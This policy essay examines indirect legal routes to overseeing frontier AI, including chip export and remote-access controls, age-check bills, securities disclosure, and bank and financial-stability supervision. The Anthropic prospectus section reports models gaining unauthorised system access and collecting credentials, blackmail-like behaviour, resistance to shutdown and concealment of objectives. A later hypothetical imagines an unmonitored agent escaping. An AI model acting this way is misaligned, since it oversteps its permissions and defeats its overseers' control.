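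The IRS also knows little about AI. Warner's condition applies to data centres that use at least 20% of their capacity for AI but, as Lautz and colleagues point out, his bill doesn't explain how to measure that share. Judging a safety audit would be much harder. The IRS could accept a certificate from an approved auditor, as it would with LEED, but someone with technical expertise would have to approve the auditors.

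Finally, a tax can't stop a company that is willing to pay it. If releasing a model without an audit would earn a developer an extra $1 billion, a $50 million rebate won't change its decision. The IRS could not order the developer to withdraw the model or end a training run, and if the developer paid the full tax, it would not have violated the tax code.

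## What can be controlled through access to computing, app stores and online services?

Chip sellers, cloud companies and app stores control access to things that developers or users need, and the law can require them to withhold it. Withholding chips prevents a developer from training a model, whereas a developer that owes a tax can pay it and continue.

### When a gatekeeper works

Reinier Kraakman, a law professor, called such companies gatekeepers in a 1986 article of that name. He was writing about wrongdoing that ordinary penalties don't deter and that intermediaries have too little reason of their own to stop. A legal duty on the intermediary can help if it can detect the wrongdoing at a reasonable cost and block it by refusing to cooperate, and if wrongdoers can't easily bypass it. A pharmacist who must see a prescription before selling strong painkillers meets these conditions fairly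 well, but much less so once buyers can order the same pills from abroad.

Kraakman compared some gatekeepers to bouncers, who turn people away at the door, and others to chaperones, who keep watch throughout the relationship. A company that sells chips outright is mostly a bouncer, since it has little control after delivery. A cloud company that rents chips by the hour can also act as a chaperone, monitoring customers while they use them. Either may turn away honest customers if the penalty for a mistake is severe.

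### Export licences for chips

The most important access control for AI is the export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of more than 3,000 kinds of goods, software and technology. An exporter finds its product on the list and checks whether it needs a licence for the destination country. It must also check the buyer against a list of restricted organisations and consider what the buyer will do with the product. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter must apply and wait for a decision. The rules also cover resale from one foreign country to another and many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

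The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move quickly. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* recounts that BIS sent Nvidia a letter in August 2022 requiring a licence for certain chips with immediate effect. When a broader rule followed that October, Nvidia modified its best chips to fall just outside the limits and sold the new versions to China. BIS banned those versions a year later. Export law exempts the bureau from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so it doesn't have to take public comments first, and companies have fewer grounds to sue.

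Officials can loosen controls just as fast. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some of the chips that Chinese buyers want.

The penalties for export violations are heavier than those in most of the AI bills. A company that exports without a licence can face a civil fine of twice the value of the sale, so an illegal shipment worth $500 million could lead to a $1 billion fine. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

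Nvidia and its few competitors meet two of Kraakman's conditions for good gatekeepers. They can easily refuse a sale, and for now buyers have no equally good source of large numbers of advanced chips, although Chinese manufacturers are trying to become one. Detecting smuggling is harder, because a smuggler can buy through a legitimate-looking company in a third country. The seller knows who placed the order but may not know where the chips end up.

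### Published models and free speech

Export law can also cover a model's weights. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026. The administration can still act against a particular company, as it did earlier in 2026 when it placed two Anthropic models under export controls.

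Export rules mostly don't cover open-weight models, because they generally don't apply to software that its owner has "published", meaning made available to the public without limits on redistribution. A developer might need a licence to send its weights privately to one customer in Beijing, but not to post the same weights where anyone in the world can download them. This gives developers that want to avoid licensing a small reason to publish their weights.

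BIS wrote this exception into its own regulations and could narrow it, but doing so might violate the First Amendment. In the 1990s a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. Courts treat a requirement to get official permission before speaking as a prior restraint, the kind of restriction they distrust most. A federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, partly because officials could refuse a licence with few limits and no prompt review by a judge. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

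Model weights may get less protection. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that they are purely functional, since they control what a computer does and no human can read them. In a 2001 ruling that supports this kind of distinction, a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a DVD-copying program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Opponents can answer that researchers publish weights so that others can study them and test the publisher's claims, which is also much of the reason for publishing source code.

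No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights. A rule against publishing one model that government tests had shown to help with biological weapons would have a decent chance of surviving a legal challenge. A rule that nobody may publish a large model without permission would be closer to the export licensing scheme for encryption code that Bernstein challenged. Direct regulation would face the same objection as export law if it required a licence before publication. A duty to test a model and report the results before publishing it would be easier to defend, since the developer could still publish.

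Another, narrower rule applies whether or not software is public. American citizens and companies need a licence before they knowingly "support" the development of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons abroad. Giving someone access to a model may count as support, but the developer will rarely know about the weapons work once strangers can download the model.

### Renting the chips instead of buying them

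A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one over the internet, with only data crossing the border. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity is not an export. That conclusion made sense when the concern was a foreign army obtaining the machine itself, but a company training a model needs only the machine's output.

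In January 2024, the Biden administration tried to address foreigners renting American computing power, using emergency powers that let a president regulate dealings with foreigners. The Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report any transaction with a foreigner that could result in a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. Through these reports, the government would have learned about training runs and had a chance to intervene.

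Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office, and President Trump then revoked the order behind the training reports. The identification duty also rests on an order that Trump signed at the end of his first term, so he could revive that part, but there is little sign that he has. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill would be less necessary if companies already had to report.

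Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. The administration went back to export law after US officials came to suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS issued a new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (Tang, 2026), overseas data centres serving such companies must identify their end users. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, because BIS considers those countries likely routes for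 smuggling.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. That is low, since 760 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, the training-run size at which California's SB 53 applies. At the same rate, 30,000 H100s would need about 98 days.

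A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting from several data centres. The rule adds together centres that are networked to work as one, so the customer would have to use unconnected sites, and training one large model across those is very slow. The rule is less of an obstacle to smaller jobs that a customer can easily split up, such as generating training data.

The rule also covers later changes in how chips are used. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the new use can need its own licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

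The rule applies when someone exports chips or changes how they are used abroad, so it still doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer, because it applied to American cloud companies wherever their machines were.

### What Congress may add

Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to remote access, giving BIS clear authority to require a licence for renting out computing hardware as well as for shipping it. The bill has passed the House but not the Senate. Such a law would make a licence requirement for renting easier to defend in court, because BIS has twice said that renting is not an export, and the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to find the best reading of a statute themselves.

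The defence bill published on 8 December 2026 would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and make businesses track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in the article, says the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and oblige Commerce to require licences for remote access. The November rule already does some of this, but a statute would be harder to undo. McGuire says the section that pushes allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment is milder than its original version.

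The tracking requirement is aimed at the chip seller's main weakness as a gatekeeper, which is that it has trouble finding out where its chips go. Under the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March, Commerce would have up to a year to require a "security mechanism" on exported chips. This could be software that checks a chip's location or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that audits on a predictable schedule would let a smuggler move the evidence first, so inspectors should arrive at random or with very little notice. Rehman has no legal training, but this is a good point and more about inspection than law. The bill would let Commerce choose the mechanism, so it could require location checks instead of audits.

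The computing measures, and the two bills on children's access to apps and chatbots, stand as follows:

| Measure | Who must act | What it requires | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer identification (2024) | American cloud companies | Verify foreign customers; report their large training runs | Proposed; unfinished when Biden left office |
| Remote-access rule | Exporters of chips and data centres abroad | Get a licence if the chips will serve Chinese companies above a threshold | In force since 19 November 2026 |
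| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce, then cloud companies | Treat remote access like an export | Passed the House |
| Cloud Security Act | Cloud companies | Allows voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Defence bill provisions | Chip exporters and Commerce | Track chips; ban some sales to China; license remote access | Text published 8 December; awaiting a House vote |
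| App Store Accountability Act | App stores | Check ages; get a parent's consent for minors' downloads | House subcommittee approved it in December 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Chatbot companies | Check ages; keep minors away from AI companions | Senate bill with 12 co-sponsors by spring 2026 |

### Age checks in app stores

The App Store Accountability Act, which Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced in May 2025, would require large app stores such as Apple's and Google's to check the age of every account holder, place each one in an age band, and link each minor's account to a parent's. Minors would need the parent's consent to download an app or buy anything in one. The stores would also tell each app's developer its users' age bands. The FTC would enforce the law, with penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could sue.

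An app store can block a download, but it is worse at detecting harm. Its operator can tell that an app contains a chatbot, but not what the chatbot says to a 14-year-old. The block is also easy to bypass, because the same chatbot usually has a website that a teenager can open in a browser if a parent refuses the app.

Unsurprisingly, Meta has supported laws of this kind and Apple has opposed them, since the laws move the work of checking ages from social media companies to app stores. A better reason for choosing the stores, based on Kraakman's theory, is that two companies control nearly all downloads on American phones, so one check at the store could replace separate checks by thousands of apps.

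The bill raises a constitutional problem because it covers every app, including newspaper and Bible apps. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography websites check ages. The Court reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that the burden on adults was incidental. But most apps contain speech that minors do have a right to see. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked Texas's own app-store law on this ground, comparing it to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door. Texas appealed.

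Supporters reply that the state is helping parents, not banning speech, and that a contract between a child and an app company is a kind of commercial transaction that has always been legally suspect. This argument is stronger for paid apps and apps that collect children's data than for a free news app. Congress could improve the bill's chances by limiting it to apps with particular risks, but someone would then have to decide which apps those are.

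On privacy, supporters point out that Apple and Google already hold payment details for many adults, and that a developer would receive an age band rather than a birth date. But a store would still have to check people who have never given it payment details. A California law that takes effect in 2027 requires less personal information, because the person who sets up a device can state the user's age without proving it. This protects privacy better, but a determined teenager can get around it more easily.

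### Age checks by chatbot companies

Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would make the company that offers a chatbot responsible for checking users' ages, so users could not avoid the check by switching from an app to a browser. The company would have to freeze existing accounts until each user proved their age, for example with a government identity document. It would then have to keep minors from using AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate friendship, romance or therapy, even if their parents approved. As introduced, the bill allows penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. It would also criminalize offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages minors towards sexual conduct or suicide.

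Supporters of the GUARD Act point to deaths such as that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who shot himself in 2024 after allegedly becoming obsessed with a companion chatbot. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* considered the act the most likely of the current AI bills to become law, but opposed it on privacy grounds.

The chatbot company is hardly an intermediary, because it often makes the product that does the harm. That makes it a better gatekeeper than an app store. It can see the conversation and change how the model behaves. A minor can get around its controls only by borrowing an adult's account, finding a foreign service that ignores the law, or running an open-weight model at home, which most 14-year-olds still can't do.

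The privacy objection is more serious for chatbots than for app stores. Adults tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that, under the bill, "every chatbot interaction could feasibly be linked to your verified identity." Deleting identity documents after each check would reduce the risk, but only if companies do it. Reason notes that AU10TIX, a company that verifies identities for TikTok and Uber, left such information exposed for more than a year. Having an outside firm confirm that a user is over 18, without learning which chatbot the check is for, would be safer than sending a passport to the chatbot company.

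The speech objection depends on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that the state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. If a companion's replies are speech, a complete ban for minors that overrides their parents looks vulnerable. Supporters can argue that the bill regulates a product designed to create emotional dependence, whatever ideas it expresses. In the Setzer family's case, the judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but that was the ruling of one trial court. The criminal provisions are probably easier to defend than the age check on all adults, because they target much more specific conduct.

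### Developers that pass no gate

Computing controls can stop a customer from training a model at all, while the age rules apply later, when people use the finished model. However, the current computing controls apply to foreigners, mainly Chinese companies.

Congress could write a domestic version that, for example, forbids cloud companies from renting out enough computing for a 10²⁶-operation training run unless the customer has passed a safety audit. The cloud company could detect such a run fairly well, because it knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long. It usually could not tell what the model had learned, because customers expect their code and data to stay private, so the audit would have to assess that.

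Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their computing power, would then need audits for runs on those machines. Google, which trains models in its own data centres, would need none unless the law treated it as its own customer. The rule would also give developers a reason to build their own data centres. Google would be responsible for enforcing the rule against Anthropic, which rents chips from it, and would be a poor choice for that role because the two compete and Google could profit if Anthropic failed.

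Binding chip sellers as well would close some of the gap. If Nvidia could sell large orders only to audited companies, developers such as Meta and SpaceX would need audits before they could fill a new data centre. But Google designs chips for its own use, so the law would also have to cover the company that manufactures them. Nvidia would also have no leverage over a customer after delivering the chips, which can run for years and train many models. Congress could cover most American frontier firms with separate rules for cloud companies, chip sellers and firms that make their own chips, but it would be simpler to place the duty on the frontier firms themselves. Controls on chips and cloud computing would still be useful as a backup, to stop a developer that ignored a direct order or to find one that regulators hadn't heard of.

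These controls do little about internal deployment. A cloud company can see that a customer's chips are busy, but it generally can't tell whether they are serving the public or running an experimental agent. Identifying customers would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the customer, OpenAI, was who it appeared to be.

The age rules apply only when a member of the public opens an app or a chatbot. They do not cover training, sales to businesses or internal use, and they do not address most of the dangers from adults. A chatbot company could verify every user's age correctly and still offer adults a model that helps them design a pathogen.

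## What can securities, banking and financial-stability law reach?

Financial law can reach a developer through its investors and customers, even if it designs its own chips and sells nothing to the government. Securities law requires a developer that sells shares to the public to tell investors about its risks. Bank supervisors expect banks to check the service they buy from a developer. The Dodd–Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, also lets regulators supervise certain companies whose failure could spread through the financial system.

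### What investors are entitled to know

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company generally can't sell shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement with the SEC. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and the "risk factors" that make the shares speculative. Once listed, the company files annual and quarterly reports, and it must report some events, such as a material cyberattack, within four business days.

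Most of these duties cover only material facts. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), whether an event that may never happen is material depends on both its probability and how large its effect on the company would be.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion learns that its new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt it. The expected loss to shareholders is $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. A reasonable investor might still want to know about the risk. But the expected loss is the same whether the disaster would kill ten thousand people or ten million, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

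Harm to outsiders therefore counts in securities law only so far as it lowers the company's value, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. If a model's bad advice injures people who never trace the injury to the model, the developer may have nothing to disclose. The usual test of materiality also excludes investors' other holdings, even though many investors own funds that hold the whole stock market and would lose money if one company's model damaged hundreds of others.

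### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on 1 June 2026. Its risk disclosures were confidential at that point, according to MLex's *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO* (2026). The public first saw them on 26 October, nearly five months later. The SEC declared the filing effective on 18 November, the same day Anthropic priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). When the offering closed two days later, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

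*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages about risk in Anthropic's 335-page filing. SpaceX's risk section took up 38 pages. Length alone is weak evidence of candour, since a specific warning can protect a company if investors sue later. But some of Anthropic's warnings are remarkable. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them.

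The filing also covers internal deployment, which most indirect rules miss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage on models that write much of the company's code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". Anthropic warned that these models, if misaligned, could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of their successors. It added that its ability to measure models' alignment may decline because they have become better at concealing their objectives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reads the filing as warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Investors need this information, and so would any official deciding whether to limit automated AI research.

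Anthropic disclosed past incidents as well as possible risks. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

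Case law gives companies a strong reason to disclose such incidents. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, because it had warned that security failures could hurt its business but had not revealed that it had already found one. A developer that describes an escape as only a possibility after one has happened risks a similar lawsuit.

The filing is less informative about safety commitments. It describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders sue to enforce that duty, but not the people affected. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share,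 $2 million is about 24,100 shares.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the trust elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth. However, the fourth needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The founders also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot determine everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

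Anthropic's main safety policy also gives investors little to enforce. In February the company described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026), which it can amend. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

### What the prospectus leaves out

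Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. He points out that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The main warning begins "Concerns have been raised" and gives no estimate of the risk. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, who runs the company, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A lawyer would have good reason to leave that number out, because nobody could defend it in court. But someone who read only the warning wouldn't learn how worried Amodei is.

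Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the more basic complaint that the prospectus presents harms as possible costs to Anthropic and doesn't describe the harm its products could do to everyone else. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks and found that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills it can cause. His general point holds, but some of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people, have nothing to do with Anthropic, and it is hard to see why a prospectus should cover them. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to others.

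Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose and the people it affects. Anthropic is one such corporation, and Chakravorti objects that its reports describe its efforts rather than its results. Congress could require every frontier developer to report its results, but that would be direct regulation.

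No independent party has to verify what a company writes about its models. The SEC's staff review a filing and ask questions, but the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the commission has not judged the document's "accuracy or adequacy". The outside auditor gives an opinion on the accounts, not the risk factors. The SEC can hold up an offering because the disclosure is inadequate but not because the product is dangerous, so a company may sell shares in a reckless project if it discloses the risks honestly.

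### When a false safety claim is fraud

Two rules do most of the work when investors sue over a false statement:

| | Section 11 of the Securities Act | SEC Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement | Any statement connected with buying or selling securities |
| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company; directors and underwriters can show that they investigated properly | Intent to deceive, or serious recklessness |
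| Silence | Omitting a required fact can be enough | Only if it makes a statement misleading |
| Who can sue | Investors who can trace their shares to the filing | Investors who traded; the SEC |

Suppose a developer sells 1.1 billion shares at $83, stating in its prospectus that it monitors every AI agent it runs internally, when in fact a third run unmonitored. One of the unmonitored agents escapes, the truth comes out and the shares fall to $75. Under section 11, investors who bought in the offering and still hold their shares could claim up to $8 each, almost $9 billion in all, without proving that anyone meant to lie. The company could reduce the sum by showing that part of the fall had another cause. The potential liability is far more than the $1 million a day in most of the AI bills, and it gives the company a strong reason to describe its monitoring accurately.

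But vague wording protects a developer here much as it does against the FTC. Courts treat a promise to "strive" for something as puffery and rarely let investors sue over it. One example is the line in Anthropic's filings that "We strive to help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI. Anthropic's account of the four models that broke into outside systems is much more specific, and a court could test whether it is true.

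Boeing's case shows that securities law can penalize a company for misleading statements about safety, but its main weakness is that it compensates investors rather than the people physically harmed. After a 737 MAX airliner crashed in October 2018, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, the company already knew that a flight-control system posed a safety problem. A second crash followed in March 2019, and the two killed 346 people. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them. The SEC set the payment aside for investors who had lost money, and the passengers' families had to rely on other laws.

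The SEC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their technology could do, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about using AI. In January 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants, with misleading investors about how often the system needed human help. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They allege that contract workers completed the purchases by hand.

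These claims were fairly easy to check because an investigator can count how many orders a human handled. A claim that a model is aligned would be much harder to disprove. The SEC could more easily check claims about procedure, such as whether a company ran a test before release or how many incidents it recorded.

The SEC has shown little interest in special disclosure rules for AI. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it and report its material effects. The commission's chairman, Paul Atkins, was sceptical and preferred the existing general rules. Anthropic prepared its prospectus under those rules, so the amount of detail about its models depended heavily on its own lawyers' view of what was material.

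### Staying private, and saying less

A company can avoid most of this by not selling shares to the public. It may raise unlimited sums privately from institutions and wealthy individuals, with no prospectus. Anthropic did so for years, and raised $65 billion in its last private round, in May 2026. A private company must normally start reporting once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, but employees who received their shares as pay don't count, and a fund with thousands of investors counts as one shareholder.

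Fraud rules still apply to private companies, as the Nate case shows, so a private developer can't legally lie to its investors about a dangerous model. But it can tell them the truth under a confidentiality agreement, and the public would learn nothing. Contract clauses leave a similar gap for companies that don't sell to the government.

Listing does affect how much a developer discloses. Gadinis expects "a lot more information" from Anthropic now that analysts and shareholders can question it regularly, partly because the company will want investors' trust. But the risk of litigation gives a developer a reason to publish less detail. Anthropic itself warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

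In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's omission violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A listed developer may therefore be able to keep quiet about a near miss in its laboratory, unless a specific reporting rule applies.

A direct duty to disclose, such as the one in California's SB 53, removes much of this temptation. Investors who rely on a developer's published framework may then have a claim if it is false. Securities law works better as an addition to direct disclosure rules than as a substitute.

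### Banks and their suppliers

Bank supervisors oversaw the use of models long before chatbots became a concern. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models used for tasks such as setting credit limits. Banks were to have each important model checked by people who had not built it, who would examine its logic and data and then compare its predictions with what happened. The guidance also covered models from outside suppliers, and banks were expected to obtain evidence from the supplier that the model worked.

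This suits a credit model, because the bank eventually finds out which borrowers repaid. A language model that summarises loan files has no single prediction to check, and its developer may replace it with a new version before the bank has finished testing the old one.

Supervisors have since loosened their expectations. The OCC told smaller banks in October 2025 that they did not have to validate every model every year. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version, intended mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new version excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and changing quickly. Frontier developers sell these products, so the best-known tool for supervising a bank's models doesn't currently cover them.

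The banking agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers still applies. It advises a bank to investigate a supplier before signing, negotiate suitable terms, monitor the service and plan how to end the arrangement. A bank that wanted to use a language model to handle customer complaints might ask the developer for test results, notice before any change of model, prompt reports of security failures and a right to audit. The guidance is not binding, but supervisors can act against a bank whose practices are unsafe or unsound, and the bank passes that pressure on to the developer through its contract.

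How much pressure a bank can put on an AI developer depends on its bargaining power. JPMorgan can probably get special terms, while a small bank will be offered the standard contract and a security certificate. Even JPMorgan's terms would concern only the service it buys. A bank has no obvious reason to ask whether an unreleased model can help design a pathogen, and the developer has no reason to tell it.

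The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets supervisors directly examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank, as though the bank were doing the work. The Act covers bookkeeping, accounting, statistical work and "similar functions". It would probably cover a model that processes loan payments but not one that drafts marketing emails. Examiners would look at data security and reliability, and the Act would give them little basis for inspecting how the developer trains its next model.

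Supervisors who examine banks one at a time can also miss a problem the banks share. Gensler and Bailey, in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), warned that many financial firms might come to depend on the same few models or sources of data. Each bank could pass its own checks, yet all of them might sell the same assets at once because their models made the same mistake. A different set of powers covers risks to the whole financial system.

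### Designating a cloud provider

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can place important companies under closer supervision. In August 2019 Representatives Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez asked it to consider doing so for the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A hacker had recently stolen data on about 100 million Americans that the bank Capital One kept on Amazon's servers, and the two members worried about how many banks relied on the same three providers.

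They proposed using Title VIII of the Act, which covers "financial market utilities", organisations that run systems for transferring, clearing or settling payments or securities among financial institutions. The council may designate a utility if its failure or disruption could spread serious liquidity or credit problems among institutions and so threaten the stability of the American financial system. The council must consider the value of the utility's transactions, its links with other institutions and the effect of a breakdown. Designation needs a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary's. A designated utility must meet federal risk-management standards and accept regular examinations.

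The council designated eight utilities in 2012, among them the main clearing houses for American shares and options. It has not designated a cloud provider, and doing so would be legally difficult. Amazon rents out computers on which a clearing house may run its system, but it does not run a system for settling payments among banks. After the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves whether the definition covers a cloud provider.

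Title I of the Act lets the council designate a nonbank financial company, but only if at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets is financial. None of the three cloud owners comes close to that threshold. A more promising provision in Title VIII lets regulators examine an outside service that is integral to a designated utility. They could inspect Amazon's work for a clearing house without designating Amazon.

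There is a good case for supervising cloud companies more closely. When part of Amazon's network failed in October 2025, customers of the payment app Venmo and the brokerage Robinhood had trouble using their accounts. But the test in Title VIII is about interruption. A provider of harmless accounting software might pose a serious problem under that test if it crashed on a busy day for settlements, while a cloud provider that hosted a model capable of designing a pathogen would pose none if it never went offline.

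A frontier developer could one day matter to financial stability if most banks ran their operations on its model and could not switch quickly. Regulators would then want backup suppliers and a tested recovery plan. Those measures would keep the model running, but if the model itself were doing the damage, the public would need it stopped.

### Can markets price the risk?

Tomei, Jain and Franklin argue in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that financial incentives could do much of what people expect from regulation. They examine insurance, auditing, procurement and investor due diligence. If developers disclosed their risks in a standard form, insurers could charge careless companies more and investors could demand a higher return from them, which would raise those companies' cost of capital. The three do not think markets alone can protect society, and they want regulators to help set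 the disclosure standards.

The sums involved could change behaviour. Anthropic itself sold about 1.1 billion of the shares in its offering. If a convincing safety audit had made buyers willing to pay 1% more, the company would have raised roughly $916 million extra before fees, enough to pay for a great deal of auditing. Investors can also react within minutes, much faster than Congress.

But investors would have to know which developer was safer, and care. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure alignment may decline, and an outside analyst will not know more than the company does. Insurers face the same shortage of data. Late in 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. An exclusion shows a company that its risk is hard to insure, but offers no discount for reducing that risk.

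Insurers could learn from frequent, moderate losses, such as chatbots that give customers wrong information or agents that delete a client's files. They would build up claims data and find out which precautions work, much as they did with fire. Catastrophes are too rare to supply that data in time. Compulsory cover would not solve this, because selling more policies would not give insurers more experience of disasters.

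The other objection would remain even if investors had perfect information. As with liability, they ignore any harm beyond the company's value, and an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. Shareholders might even favor the risk. For the $1 trillion developer, the 1-in-1,000 disaster is an expected loss to shareholders of only $1 billion. If releasing the model early would add $3 billion in profit, well-informed shareholders would want the company to do so.

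Anthropic's investors have limited power to press for caution, even if they want it. The founders control most shareholder votes, and by Mowshowitz's count the company had $131 billion in hand before the offering, so it did not urgently need anyone's approval to keep building. But it has committed about $750 billion to computing, according to Mills, and will have to earn or raise most of that. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly, and wondered whether competition from Chinese models would make American developers rethink their guardrails.

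## What did the same approach achieve in cybersecurity?

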